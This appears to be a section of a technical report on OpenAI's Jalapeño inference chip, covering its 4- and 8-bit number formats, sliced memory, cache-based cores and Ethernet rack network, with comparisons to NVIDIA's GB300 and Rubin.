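The matrix engine works with two compact number formats, MXFP4 and MXFP8. An MXFP4 value has one bit for the sign, two for the exponent and one for the fraction, so it can represent only eight magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Each block of 32 values shares an 8-bit scale factor, always a power of two, so that the format can cover a useful range.

For example, a block might contain 0.70, −0.31, 0.12 and 0.02, with 0.70 as its largest value. The usual rule is to choose the scale that brings the largest value to between 4 and 8. Here that scale is 1/8, since 0.70 ÷ 1/8 = 5.6. The encoder divides every value by the scale and rounds to the nearest number on the list. To recover a value, the chip multiplies the stored number by the scale.

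MXFP8 works the same way but can represent more values. In its common variant, with four exponent bits and three fraction bits, the scale for this block would be 1/512.

| Original | Stored in MXFP4 | Recovered | Stored in MXFP8 | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 6 | 0.75 | 352 | 0.6875 |
| −0.31 | −2 | −0.25 | −160 | −0.3125 |
| 0.12 | 1 | 0.125 | 60 | 0.1172 |
| 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0.0195 |

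The 8-bit values are all within 2.5% of the originals. In 4 bits, −0.31 is off by almost a fifth and 0.02 rounds to zero. A single large number makes these errors worse across its block. If the block also contained a 7, the scale would rise to 1, so 0.70 would become 0.5, −0.31 would become −0.5 and 0.12 would also round to zero.

The shared scale adds only a quarter of a bit per value, for a total of 4.25 bits in MXFP4 and 8.25 in MXFP8. It also simplifies the arithmetic, because the array can multiply and add the small numbers within a block and then apply the scales once, which only changes the exponent of the result.

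### Peak speed in 4 and 8 bits

According to Tom's Hardware, Jalapeño's peak speed is 13.4 PFLOP/s in MXFP4 and 3.4 PFLOP/s in MXFP8. Moving from 8 bits to 4 therefore makes its arithmetic about four times as fast, whereas moving from 16 bits to 8 on the TPU v5e only doubles the speed.

The design of a multiplier helps explain the fourfold gap. In *Inside an AI Chip*, a transcript of the MatX interview, Pope builds a multiply-accumulate unit from logic gates. Every bit of one number must multiply every bit of the other, so the circuit's area grows with the square of the bit width. An MXFP4 value has two significant bits, including a leading 1 that the format does not store, and the common type of MXFP8 value has four, so one multiplication takes 4 single-bit products in MXFP4 and 16 in MXFP8.

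The adders and wiring do not shrink as fast, so going from 8 bits to 4 does not automatically quadruple the speed. Podcast Digest gives a threefold gain for NVIDIA's B300, the GPU in the GB300. Tom's Hardware lists 10 PFLOP/s in 8 bits and 15 in 4 bits for the same generation, but only the 8-bit figure appears to include the speed gained by skipping zeros. Without zero-skipping, the 8-bit rate would be about 5 PFLOP/s, which also gives a threefold gain. On these figures, Jalapeño's peak arithmetic speed per watt of TDP is 79% higher than the GB300's in 4 bits but only 36% higher in 8 bits.

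Compared with a 4-bit model, an 8-bit model takes about twice as long to read its weights during decode and about four times as long to complete prefill, where arithmetic is the limit. For a model that uses 30 billion weights per token, the matrix arithmetic for an 8,000-token prompt would take at least 36 milliseconds on one chip in MXFP4 and 141 in MXFP8. The 8-bit model would reach the compute limit at a batch of about 110 tokens instead of 220, so it would benefit less from larger batches.

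The chip reaches its full 13.4 PFLOP/s only when both the weights and the activations are in 4 bits. ServeTheHome reports that the slides give the figure for "mxfp4 by mxfp4" multiplication. Many 4-bit models keep their activations in 8 or 16 bits, because activations often include a few large values that reduce the precision of the others in their block. OpenAI has not published the chip's speed for these combinations. The slides also mention a circuit for multiplying 16-bit BF16 numbers, but the published specifications give no peak rate for it.

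OpenAI ran its benchmarks of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2.5 in MXFP4, the format that suits Jalapeño best. Shan and colleagues confirmed that the models' scores on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, were on par with those on NVIDIA's chips. This rules out a serious loss of accuracy from rounding or faulty kernels, but such easy problems might not reveal a small one on harder tasks.

Tom's Hardware cautions that MXFP4 may not be enough for training. Training changes each weight in many tiny steps. In the example block, the largest value that can be stored is 0.75 and the next one down is 0.5, so a change of 0.001 to a weight of 0.75 would be lost in rounding. Training systems avoid this by keeping a more precise copy of the weights, and they often do much of the other arithmetic in 8 or 16 bits. If Jalapeño had to train in MXFP8, it would have only a quarter of its peak speed. This matters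 little for OpenAI, which built the chip for inference.

The clock speed is less certain than the peak rates. Tom's Hardware reported in August that chips in OpenAI's labs ran at 1.70 GHz and that engineers planned to raise this to 1.80 GHz. The increase would add 6% to peak arithmetic speed. OpenAI said the June samples already ran at the target frequency, so the target may have risen since.

It is also unclear which clock speed the 13.4 PFLOP/s figure is based on. At 1.70 GHz, it works out to about 61,600 multiply-adds per cycle in each slice, which is an unusual number for a regular grid. With 65,536 multipliers (256 × 256) per slice, the chip would reach 13.4 PFLOP/s at 1.60 GHz. If the slices have that many, the published figure is conservative, and the chip could reach 15.1 PFLOP/s at 1.80 GHz. This is a guess from the arithmetic, and no disclosure mentions 1.60 GHz.

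### A cache where others use a scratchpad

A matrix engine needs its next inputs stored nearby. Most accelerators keep them in a scratchpad, a small on-chip memory that software controls directly. IBM's Spyre, for example, has 2 MB of it for each of its 32 cores, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *New AI Processors Architectures Balance Speed With Efficiency*. The program directs a copying circuit, called a DMA engine, to bring in a block of data, then waits at a barrier until the copy is complete. Data enters and leaves the scratchpad only on the program's instructions, so the programmer knows what is there and how long it takes to read.

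Jalapeño's cores have an L1 cache instead of a scratchpad. When a core requests an address, the cache returns the data if it already has a copy. Otherwise it fetches the data from memory and keeps a copy. The program doesn't have to manage each transfer. Shan and colleagues call this a large departure from other accelerators, which they say all use scratchpads. The contrast is less sharp for NVIDIA's GPUs, which also have L1 caches, although their fastest matrix kernels rely mainly on a scratchpad called shared memory.

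The main argument for the cache is that it avoids fixed delays, such as waiting at barriers, which matter most when there is little work between them. A 2,880 × 2,880 matrix takes up 4.4 MB in MXFP4, which Jalapeño can read from HBM in 0.29 microseconds. If a barrier added 0.1 microseconds, an illustrative figure, the chip would reach only 74% of its memory bandwidth on that matrix. With the same delay on a matrix ten times as large, it would reach about 97%.

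Out-of-order execution also reduces waiting. Suppose a program loads a block of weights, multiplies it by activations and then calculates a softmax on other data already in the core. A simple in-order core stalls at the multiplication until the weights arrive, but an out-of-order core can calculate the softmax in the meantime because the softmax doesn't depend on the weights. The extra circuits needed to track dependencies between instructions take up area and use power.

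GPUs cope with slow memory by switching between many groups of threads, so that some can work while others wait for data, as the engineer zartbot explains in *重新设计推理芯片* ("Redesigning the inference chip"). With a small batch, there are too few groups to keep the GPU busy during these waits. zartbot had earlier urged NVIDIA to give each of the GPU's processors a core that can issue several instructions at once, and sees Jalapeño's design as the same idea. zartbot also says that OpenAI removed the large L2 cache that all the processors on a GPU share.

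A cache helps when a program needs the same data again soon, but during decode the chip uses most weights once per step, and by the next step billions of other weights have replaced them. A cache alone therefore can't deliver weights on time, so the core must request them from HBM before it needs them, which is called prefetching. The matrix engine stalls if a request goes out too late, while data that arrives too early may push out something the core still needs.

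TechInsights considers DMA transfers into a scratchpad more deterministic for this reason, and Shan and colleagues also find prefetching less predictable and harder to reason about. OpenAI, however, describes Jalapeño as a "clear, predictable programming target". Both descriptions can be accurate. Each slice's short path to its own memory makes the time for a single access easier to predict, but whether a particular piece of data is in the cache when it is needed still depends on everything the kernel has done before. Shan and colleagues think OpenAI relies on Codex, its coding agent, to find a good prefetch pattern for each matrix shape by testing kernels against detailed traces of the hardware.

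## Memory divided into slices, each next to its own cores

At Hot Chips, OpenAI calculated how fast a rack of 128 Jalapeños could generate tokens if reading weights were the only thing that took time. The rack can read 128 × 15.4 TB/s, or about 1.97 petabytes per second (PB/s), and a model with a trillion weights takes up 0.5 TB at 4 bits per weight. The rack could therefore read the whole model about 3,940 times a second and give each user one token per pass. The chip falls well short of this rate.

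OpenAI's slide listed a lower ceiling of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens per second for each user, according to ServeTheHome. The difference probably comes from rounding, because the slide gave the rack's bandwidth only as more than 1 PB/s. Dividing 1 PB/s by the model's 0.5 TB gives 2,000 tokens per second, and dividing it by the 1 TB the same model takes up in 8 bits gives 1,000. The slide also listed a ceiling of 5,000 to 10,000 with speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass. The fivefold increase implies about five tokens per pass.

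Real systems are much slower. zartbot estimates that most inference software on GPUs of the GB300's generation gives each user of a trillion-weight model 100 to 200 tokens per second at most. OpenAI measured Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion weights, at up to 694 tokens per second per user on Jalapeño and 182 on the GB300.

The memory uses even less of its bandwidth than these speeds suggest, because Kimi K2.5 is a mixture of experts and uses only about 32 billion weights for each token, or 17 GB in MXFP4. Serving a single user therefore requires reading 11.8 TB/s of weights at 694 tokens per second and 3.1 TB/s at 182. Both rates are below one chip's bandwidth, although the model needs several chips to hold it. The ceiling on OpenAI's slide applies to a model that uses all its weights for every token, or to a batch large enough to use every expert.

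Adding chips is an expensive way to get more speed because each one adds memory capacity along with bandwidth. *RPU* (2026), which proposes a different inference chip, calls this problem the "memory overprovisioning paradox". The 128 Jalapeños have 27 TiB of memory in total, and the trillion-weight model fills less than 2% of it. Caches for many users can occupy the rest, but an operator who wants very fast answers for a few users pays for memory that stays empty. *RPU* proposes HBM stacks with the same bandwidth and less capacity. OpenAI uses standard stacks and tries to make better use of their bandwidth.

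### Waiting on a shared memory

On a GPU, any core can read any address, which makes programming easier because a program doesn't need to know where its data is. Most requests pass through the shared L2 cache. In its slides, OpenAI attributed slow responses to long paths to memory, contention in shared memory systems and synchronisation overhead across the whole chip.

A long path wastes bandwidth when there is little to read. To keep memory busy, a chip must have enough requests under way to cover the time each one takes:

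**data in flight = bandwidth × delay**

If a memory request takes, for example, 1 microsecond, a GPU with 8 TB/s of bandwidth needs 8 MB in flight at all times to use its full bandwidth. Each 2,880 × 2,880 matrix in GPT-OSS 120B takes up 4.4 MB in MXFP4. If a kernel reads one such matrix and then stops, it waits 1 microsecond for the first data and takes another 0.55 microseconds to receive the matrix, so it uses about a third of the bandwidth.

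The physical layout of a GPU adds to the delay. zartbot explains that NVIDIA has divided the L2 cache into two partitions since its Ampere generation, because a single partition could no longer supply all the cores. Reading from the far partition takes about 200 extra cycles on Hopper, the H100's generation, and almost 400 on Blackwell, which has two dies and four partitions. At about 1.9 GHz, 400 cycles take 0.2 microseconds. If a token requires 500 reads that each depend on the one before, the extra cycles could add as much as 0.1 milliseconds.

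Contention makes the delay longer and less regular. When many cores send requests to the same part of the cache, the requests queue, and the wait can be longer than the transfer itself. zartbot expects this to get worse on Rubin, where HBM4 supplies data almost as fast as the L2 cache can pass it on. zartbot puts the total memory bandwidth of Rubin's two dies at 22 TB/s and guesses that programs will reach only 60–70% of it, or 13 to 15 TB/s. The pin speed that Shan and colleagues give implies a lower total of 19.7 TB/s.

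Synchronisation is slow because GPU cores run independently. Before one core can safely use results from all the others, it needs a fence, an operation that makes it wait until their earlier writes are visible. The hardware cannot predict when each core will finish, so it has to check them all. Contention adds to the wait. Qiang and colleagues found that H100 signals took about six times as long in heavy traffic as in moderate traffic.

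The slides also mentioned centralised access to the network. If hundreds of cores must send messages through a few shared controllers, the cores have to wait their turn. zartbot adds that an incoming message often cannot notify a GPU core directly, so it writes a flag into the GPU's main memory, and the core has to keep checking that flag.

The roofline rule leaves out all these delays, during which a chip may use neither its arithmetic units nor its bandwidth fully. zartbot treats this stalling as a separate condition.

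NVIDIA also sells a system aimed at these delays, the Groq 3 LPX, which it says is for work where "coordination overhead and jitter can quickly become visible to users". Its chips have fast memory on the die. A tray of eight chips can read this memory at 1.2 PB/s, about ten times the HBM bandwidth of eight Jalapeños, but the tray holds only 4 GB. A trillion-weight model in 4 bits would need 125 trays, or 1,000 chips, to fit entirely in this memory, while three Jalapeños have enough capacity for it.

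### Sixty-four slices and two networks

Jalapeño keeps the HBM but shortens the path to it. Each of the 64 core slices has fast local access to its own portion of memory. Tom's Hardware calls this "NUMA-style", after the non-uniform memory access of large servers, in which each processor reaches its own memory faster than memory attached to another processor.

If memory and bandwidth are divided evenly, each of the 64 slices gets about 3.4 GiB and 241 GB/s. The six HBM stacks have 192 channels in total, which would give each slice three. Three stacks probably sit along each side of the die, and each set of three would then serve 32 slices. OpenAI has not published the mapping, so this arrangement is a guess from the numbers.

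A request to local memory doesn't have to cross a shared cache or compete with requests from 63 other slices. It also travels a shorter distance, which saves energy. Shan and colleagues believe that the simpler memory system and on-chip network save a lot of power compared with NVIDIA's and Google's designs, but give no figure.

Slices still need to exchange results, and Jalapeño has two networks for this. The collective network handles common communication patterns, such as adding up partial results from all the slices. The general on-chip network handles everything else and links the slices to the scale-up network, which connects to other chips.

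Separate wiring keeps these frequent, urgent exchanges from queuing behind ordinary traffic. It can also reduce the need for fences, because a total that includes a contribution from every slice cannot arrive until all of them have finished that step. OpenAI has not disclosed either network's delay or bandwidth, or whether the collective network adds the numbers in transit or only delivers them to cores that add them.

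This layout is much of the hardware behind OpenAI's claim in June that Jalapeño would run much closer to its theoretical peak. The measurements are consistent with the claim but do not isolate the effect of the slices. At its fastest setting, Jalapeño ran Kimi K2.5 3.8 times as fast as the GB300, with 1.9 times the memory bandwidth per package. If both machines used the same number of chips, the extra bandwidth alone would explain at most a 1.9-fold speedup. The slices may explain some of the rest, but so may the cores, the links between chips and the kernels.

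### A matrix multiplication across slices

The 2×2 matrix from the systolic array example shows what has to cross between slices. Token A has the values (5, 1), and the matrix has the weights (2, 1) in its top row and (3, 4) in its bottom row. Suppose one slice stores the top row and another the bottom row. The first slice needs only the 5, which it multiplies by its weights to get (10, 5). The second needs only the 1 and gets (3, 4). The collective network then combines these partial sums into the result, (13, 9).

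The slices could instead store one column each. Both would then need the 5 and the 1, but each would compute one of the two results by itself. Dividing the matrix by columns avoids the final addition that dividing it by rows requires, but every slice must first receive the whole input.

Programs can combine the two methods when one multiplication follows another. If they divide the first matrix by columns and the second by rows, each slice already has the part of the first result that it needs for the second multiplication. The slices then have to exchange data only once for both multiplications.

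In Llama 2-13B, a typical attention weight matrix is 5,120 by 5,120 and takes up 13.9 MB in MXFP4. When the matrix is divided by rows, each slice stores 80 rows, or 218 KB, which it can read in 0.9 microseconds. For each token, the slice produces 5,120 partial sums, about 20 KB in 32-bit numbers. The weights stay in the slice, and the partial sums take up less than a tenth as much space.

With 64 tokens in the batch, each slice still reads 218 KB of weights but produces 1.3 MB of partial sums. The bandwidth of the collective network therefore matters more for large batches than for small ones, which depend mainly on the network's delay. Shan and colleagues note that the chip can overlap exchanges of partial sums with other computation.

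### An attention step across slices

The KV cache, which attention reads, can also stay in place. For one conversation of 8,192 tokens, Llama 2-13B's cache takes 168 MB per layer at 16 bits. If each slice stores the keys and values for 128 of those tokens, it holds 2.6 MB per layer.

To compute attention, the chip first sends the new token's query, a set of vectors, to every slice. Each slice compares the query with its own 128 keys and gets a score for each key. Softmax depends on all 8,192 scores, but each slice has only 128 of them.

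Each slice can do most of the work alone. For each attention head, slice *i* finds its largest score, *mᵢ*. It subtracts *mᵢ* from each of its scores and takes the exponential, which gives each token a provisional weight. It then calculates the sum of these weights, *sᵢ*, and the weighted sum of its value vectors, *oᵢ*. With *m* as the largest score on any slice, the exact result is

**output = Σ e^(mᵢ − m) oᵢ ÷ Σ e^(mᵢ − m) sᵢ**

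The exponential factors put the results from all the slices on the same scale. For each of the model's 40 heads, each slice sends two numbers and a vector of 128 numbers, or about 21 KB across all the heads. The 64 slices together send 1.3 MB, less than 1% of the cache they have read.

GPUs can divide attention in the same way, but their keys and values still pass through the shared memory system, and their cores usually exchange partial results through it too. Jalapeño's advantage should be greatest when each slice has little to read. In this example, reading the local part of the cache takes 11 microseconds, so a 1-microsecond exchange would add only about 9%. With a cache one-fifth the size, as in many newer models, reading would take 2.2 microseconds and the same exchange would add about 45%.

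### Operations per byte

Shorter paths help Jalapeño use its bandwidth. At peak rates, the chip can perform about 870 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory (13.4 PFLOP/s ÷ 15.4 TB/s). A dense 4-bit model, which uses all its weights for every token, therefore reaches the arithmetic limit at a batch of about 218 tokens, or 231 counting the shared scale factors in MXFP4.

The table compares the chips at one batch size below this limit and one above it. Speed per watt is in trillions of operations per second per watt of TDP, for dense 4-bit weights and without a KV cache.

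| | Jalapeño | GB300 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch at which arithmetic becomes the limit | 218 | 469 | about 445 |
| Highest speed per watt, batch of 64 | 5.6 | 1.5 | 2.2–2.8 |
| Highest speed per watt, batch of 512 | 19.1 | 10.7 | 15.2–19.4 |

With 64 tokens, memory limits all three chips, and Jalapeño can do at least twice as much work per watt as Rubin. With 512, arithmetic is the limit, and Jalapeño is about level with the 1,800 W version of Rubin. Jalapeño's advantage on paper over Rubin therefore comes mainly from small and medium batches. These figures are upper bounds, so delays in the memory system could change how the chips rank in practice.

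Long conversations can keep Jalapeño from reaching the arithmetic limit. In MXFP4, the weights of a model like Llama 2-13B take up 7 GB of the package's 232 GB (216 GiB). If each user has a 16-bit cache of 1.34 GB, one-fifth the size of Llama 2's, about 167 users fill the remaining memory, fewer than the 218 needed to reach that limit. Users cannot share these caches, which would also make up nearly all the data the chip reads.

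Jalapeño takes 15 milliseconds to read its full memory once. If that memory is full of caches that the chip needs at every step, each user can get at most 66 tokens per second. A GB300 takes more than 35 milliseconds by the same calculation, so Jalapeño can fill much more of its memory than a GB300 can before its answers become slow.

### Data in the right place

A GPU usually spreads neighbouring addresses over all its memory channels, which automatically keeps them about equally busy. Jalapeño's slices lose some of this balance. If a program scattered its data at random, only one read in 64 would be local, and the rest would cross the general network. Shan and colleagues think the design is feasible because a language model's data exchanges follow a few known patterns, so software can place weights and caches to suit them.

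Even when every read is local, one slice may have to read much more data than another. Suppose 64 users share a chip and each slice stores one user's cache, so attention requires no exchange of partial results between slices. If 63 conversations have 2,000 tokens and one has 32,000, most slices finish early and wait for the one with the longest conversation. On average, the slices use less than 8% of their bandwidth. Dividing every conversation among all 64 slices would make this step about thirteen times as fast, but would require more exchanges between slices.

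Storing each expert whole on one slice creates a similar problem. Cohere's North Mini Code chooses 8 of 128 experts for each token. With two experts on each slice, a single user's token would keep at most 8 of the 64 slices busy, so the chip could use no more than an eighth of its bandwidth in that layer. Software can instead split each expert across all 64 slices. Each slice would then get 45 columns of a matrix 2,880 columns wide, so support for small matrix shapes would help. OpenAI has not said how it divides experts or caches within the chip.

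Faulty memory channels could also cause imbalance. If each slice has three channels and the factory switches one off, the chip loses very little bandwidth, but that slice loses a third. If every slice held the same amount of data, that slice would take 50% longer to read its data, and the others would have to wait. Software could avoid most of this loss by giving the slice less data, but the data layout would then differ slightly for each such chip.

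### Data at the right time

Local memory is still far slower than the cores. At 241 GB/s and an illustrative delay of 0.5 microseconds, each slice needs 120 KB of data in flight to keep its memory busy, or 7.7 MB across the chip. This is about as much as the GPU in the earlier example needed, because Jalapeño's delay is shorter but its bandwidth is nearly twice as high.

The cores therefore have to prefetch the next weights while they work on the current ones. This is straightforward in a dense model because the order of the layers never changes. A slice can also start fetching the next layer's weights while it waits for a total from the collective network, because the weights don't depend on that total. In a 1-microsecond wait, it could fetch 241 KB if its cache had room. OpenAI has not published the cache sizes.

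It is not entirely clear whether the hardware or the program decides what to prefetch. TechInsights describes hardware prefetching, in which circuits must anticipate what a program will need. Shan and colleagues give the example of a program that waits at a semaphore, a marker that holds it back until the prefetched data is ready. This suggests that programs have at least some control over prefetching. The chip may use both methods.

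Prefetching is harder with a mixture of experts, because the router must first choose which experts to use. The chip could fetch likely experts in advance, but wrong guesses would waste bandwidth and cache space. If it waited for the router instead, a delay of 0.5 microseconds in each of 60 layers would add 30 microseconds per token. That is only 2% of the 1.44 milliseconds per token that OpenAI measured for Kimi K2.5, but it would matter more as other delays shrink.

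## The Broadcom switches and the rack

Jalapeño's slices shorten the path between memory and cores inside one package, but the largest models need several packages. The weights of Kimi K2.5 alone fill more than two. Using more chips than a model needs for capacity speeds up each answer. At a single chip's memory bandwidth, reading the 17 GB of weights that Kimi K2.5 uses for one token would take 1.1 milliseconds. Eight chips that share the work evenly need 0.14 milliseconds, and 32 chips need 0.03. With 32 chips, exchanging results can easily take longer than reading the weights.

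### What the chips send one another

Tensor parallelism splits each layer's matrices across several chips. If software pairs column and row cuts, as it can across slices, the chips add their partial results twice in a typical layer, once in attention and once in the feed-forward part. This exchange, called an all-reduce, leaves every chip with the complete sum.

DeepSeek R1 has 61 layers and needs two all-reduces per layer, or 122 per token. Each layer is 7,168 numbers wide, so the vector for one token takes up 14 KB at 16 bits. With eight chips, each one usually adds up an eighth of the vector and sends the finished part to the others, so each chip sends about 25 KB in total. At 600 GB/s, that takes 0.04 microseconds. The fixed delay of the exchange is much longer. If each all-reduce takes 1.5 microseconds, as Davies and colleagues assume for large groups of chips, all 122 take 183 microseconds,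 or 13% of the 1.43 milliseconds per token that OpenAI measured for this model at its fastest setting.

In prefill, bandwidth matters far more than delay. For an 8,000-token prompt, each of the eight chips sends about 200 MB per all-reduce, and the 122 all-reduces take 41 milliseconds in total at 600 GB/s. The matrix arithmetic would take only 5.5 milliseconds at peak MXFP4 speed. Software can overlap some of this traffic with computation, or give each chip different tokens to process instead of a share of every matrix.

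Expert parallelism keeps each expert whole and places different experts on different chips. DeepSeek R1's router picks 8 of 256 experts for each token. The chip processing the token sends its vector to the chips that hold those experts, and they send their results back. The destinations change with every token and layer, so the traffic comes in bursts and may go to any chip in the group.

Expert parallelism also involves much less data per chip. Suppose 128 chips process a batch of 1,024 tokens. With tensor parallelism, every chip has partial sums for all 1,024 tokens and sends 29 MB per all-reduce. With expert parallelism, each chip is responsible for eight tokens. If vectors go out in 8 bits and results return in 16, each chip sends about 1.4 MB per layer. Expert parallelism can therefore use slower links, but it benefits from reaching more chips, because each chip then reads fewer experts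 from memory.

OpenAI's network follows this division. According to ServeTheHome, the Hot Chips slides list 600 GB/s per chip within a local domain of 128 chips, used for tensor parallelism, and 200 GB/s per chip across a global domain of 2,048 chips, used for expert parallelism. A local domain is one rack, and the global domain joins 16 racks.

### Six switches for 128 chips

Both networks start at the 32 serial lanes of the package's I/O chiplet. Shan and colleagues report that 24 lanes serve the local network and 8 the global one. They describe these as 800G lanes, but 24 lanes of 800 Gb/s would carry 2,400 GB/s, four times the 600 GB/s they give for the local network. Their total works out to 200 Gb/s per lane, a speed OpenAI confirmed when it took questions after its talk, according to Tom's Hardware. It also fits Richard Ho's remarks at a 2026 optics conference that the industry was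 still moving to lanes of 224 Gb/s, with 448 Gb/s in development (Converge Digest, 2026). The "800" may come from the combined bandwidth of all 32 lanes, which is 800 GB/s.

The lanes lead to Broadcom's Tomahawk 6, an Ethernet switch chip. A switch reads the destination address on each packet and sends the packet out through the right port. Tomahawk 6 can handle 102.4 Tb/s, twice as much as its predecessor, through either 512 lanes of 200 Gb/s or 1,024 lanes of 100 Gb/s. Broadcom shipped the first chips in June 2025 (insideHPC, *Broadcom Ships Tomahawk 6 102.4 Tbps Switch*, 2025) and announced volume production on 12 March 2026 (Broadcom, 2026).

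Each rack has six of these switches for the local network, and they match the chips exactly:

**128 chips × 4.8 Tb/s = 614.4 Tb/s = 6 switches × 102.4 Tb/s**

Shan and colleagues report that every chip connects to all six switches, so any chip can reach any other in the rack through a single switch. Each chip's 24 local lanes work out to four per switch, and four lanes from each of 128 chips fill each switch's 512 ports.

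Broadcom recommends this layout. In *High Performance Ethernet Solutions for HPC/AI Clusters*, slides from the company's switch division, Kalkunte (2025) argues that one level of switches costs less than several, adds less delay and makes congestion easier to control. The switches work as independent planes, and each accelerator spreads its traffic over them. If one of the six switches in a Jalapeño rack fails, every chip loses 100 GB/s of bandwidth but can still reach the other 127.

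A torus, in which each chip connects only to its neighbours, would need no switches. *RailX* (2025), which proposes a network for training systems, notes that a torus suits the traffic of older kinds of parallelism, including tensor parallelism. A torus suits expert parallelism less well, because a vector may have to go to a distant chip. In a torus of 4 × 4 × 8 chips, a message to a random chip takes four hops on average, passing through other chips.

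### A half-flattened Clos

The local switches have no ports left for other racks, so the global network needs its own switches. OpenAI calls the overall arrangement a "half-flattened" two-level Clos.

A Clos network joins many switches so that they work like one much larger switch. In a two-level network, chips connect to leaf switches and every leaf connects to every spine switch, so a message between leaves passes through three switches. A leaf normally uses half its ports for chips and half for the spine, so that all its chips can send data to other leaves at full speed. With 512-port switches, 512 leaves can each serve 256 connections, or 131,072 in total. Converge Digest gives about the same number, 131,000 GPUs, for the two-level Ethernet design that OpenAI uses for training.

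Such a network would need 256 leaf switches and 128 spine switches to give all 2,048 Jalapeños their full 6.4 Tb/s. It would also send every chip's full bandwidth up to the spine, mostly over optical links. OpenAI instead keeps three-quarters of the bandwidth inside the rack, where one level of switches is enough.

That may be what "half-flattened" means, since the local network is flat and only the global one spans several levels. Neither ServeTheHome nor Tom's Hardware gives a definition from OpenAI, so this is a guess.

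The bandwidth budget for the global network starts with

**128 chips × 1.6 Tb/s = 204.8 Tb/s per rack**

Two Tomahawk 6 switches could handle this much bandwidth, but they would have no ports left for links to other racks. Shan and colleagues think each rack has four switches, which would provide 409.6 Tb/s, half for the chips and half for links to other racks.

| | Local network | Global network |
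|---|---|---|
| Chips connected | 128 | 2,048 |
| Lanes per chip | 24 | 8 |
| Bandwidth per chip, each way | 600 GB/s | 200 GB/s |
| Total from the chips in one rack | 614.4 Tb/s | 204.8 Tb/s |
| Tomahawk 6 switches per rack | 6 | 4 (estimate) |
| Switch capacity per rack | 614.4 Tb/s | 409.6 Tb/s |
| Capacity left for other racks | none | 204.8 Tb/s |

On this estimate, 16 racks contain 160 switches, compared with 384 for the full Clos, but each chip can send only a quarter as much data out of the rack as it could with the full Clos.

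### Between the racks

The 204.8 Tb/s that leaves each rack travels as light. Each rack needs 128 optical transceivers of 1.6 Tb/s to convert the signals. Shan and colleagues infer that the fibres then go through optical circuit switches installed in every rack, but the published reports of OpenAI's slides mention only the Tomahawk 6 switches.

An optical circuit switch steers light from one fibre into another, for example with tiny mirrors. It does not read packets or convert the light into electrical signals, so it uses little power and adds almost no delay. But each fibre connects to only one other at a time, and changing the connections takes much longer than sending a packet. If optical circuit switches connect Jalapeño's racks, data would pass through one Tomahawk 6 in the sender's rack and one in the receiver's. The network would need no spine switches, which would be another reason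 to call it half-flattened.

Shan and colleagues also describe the global network as "rail-only", with eight rails. In the usual version of this design, chips in the same position in every tray form a rail, and the links between racks join only chips on the same rail. Jalapeño's trays hold eight chips each, so a rail would contain 256 chips, 16 from each rack. To reach a chip on a different rail in another rack, data would first cross the local network to a neighbouring chip on the destination's rail, then travel along that rail.

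Each rail would have 16 of a rack's 128 optical links, enough for one direct link to each of the 15 other racks and one spare. This wiring is only a guess from the numbers, but it would suit expert parallelism, which spreads its traffic over many destinations. It would work badly if all 16 chips on a rail sent data to the same rack at once, because they would share one link and get 12.5 GB/s each instead of 200. The optical switches could give a busy pair of racks more links, but not quickly enough to keep up with changes in expert routing from token to token.

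The public benchmarks show little about how well the global network works. Shan and colleagues describe a large model running first on groups of 8 chips and, eight days later, on groups of 32, both small enough to fit inside one rack.

They estimate that the scale-up network makes up about 10% of the system's cost, and consider that worth paying to be able to serve future models with 10 to 20 trillion weights or contexts of 2 to 4 million tokens. A model with 20 trillion weights would fit in one rack without the global network, since it takes up 10.6 TB in MXFP4 and a rack has 29.7 TB of memory. Long contexts would fill the rest quickly. If the KV cache per token were one-fifth the size of Llama 2-13B's, a conversation of 4 million tokens would take up about 655 GB, nearly the memory of three chips. A rack holding the 20-trillion-weight model would have room for 29 such conversations.

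### Ethernet or NVLink

NVIDIA connects its GPUs with NVLink, a proprietary link with its own switches. The version for Rubin carries 3.6 TB/s per GPU in both directions combined, twice as much as the Blackwell version, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. The table gives the bandwidth in one direction, for comparison with Jalapeño's local network.

| | Jalapeño | GB300 | Rubin |
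|---|---|---|---|
| Packages in one rack | 128 | 72 | 72 |
| Link bandwidth per package | 0.6 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s |
| Link bandwidth per watt of TDP | 0.86 GB/s | 0.64 GB/s | 0.78–1.0 GB/s |
| Memory bandwidth ÷ link bandwidth | 26 | 9 | 11 |

A Rubin package has three times Jalapeño's local bandwidth, but the two have similar bandwidth per watt. OpenAI could have matched Rubin's 1.8 TB/s over Ethernet by using 72 lanes of 200 Gb/s, but the extra lanes would have taken up more of the package's edge, and the rack would have needed 18 local switches instead of six.

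NVLink's switches can also do arithmetic on the data passing through them, up to 14.4 trillion 8-bit operations per second in each Rubin switch tray. When a switch adds up the partial results, each chip sends its vector once and receives the total. This nearly halves the data each chip sends and removes a step from the exchange.

Broadcom's Tomahawk Ultra Ethernet switch has a similar feature. Kalkunte puts the delay through the switch at about 250 nanoseconds, and the delay from one accelerator to another at less than 400. Tomahawk Ultra has half the capacity of Tomahawk 6, so a Jalapeño rack would need twelve. Kalkunte's slides list neither a delay nor built-in arithmetic for Tomahawk 6. Jalapeño's chips therefore probably do the additions themselves, and the rack may be somewhat slower on small messages in exchange for needing fewer switches.

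An ordinary Ethernet switch drops packets when its queues are full, and the sender has to detect the loss and resend them. One such retry could delay a whole all-reduce. Broadcom's specification for scale-up Ethernet avoids most of these losses. A sender transmits only when the receiver has buffer space, and each link resends damaged packets itself. The specification also has the accelerator pack small transfers together so that packet headers take up less of the bandwidth. OpenAI has confirmed that Jalapeño uses Ethernet, but not whether it follows this specification.

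The main arguments for Ethernet are supply and scale. At an industry summit, Ram Velaga of Broadcom called it the only open, economical and scalable way to connect AI systems at every distance, from within a rack to between datacentres, according to Converge Digest. Broadcom sells the switches, so this is partly a sales pitch. But the group Velaga introduced there to standardise Ethernet for scale-up networks includes NVIDIA as well as OpenAI, AMD, Meta and Microsoft. Kalkunte also points out that Ethernet could already connect 256 or more accelerators with one level of switches, more than proprietary links could at the time.

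Another reason for OpenAI to choose Ethernet was that it already runs its training clusters on Ethernet, with a protocol it helped develop, and knows how such networks fail. OpenAI says that some links and switches are always broken in any cluster of that size.

### Trays, cables and power

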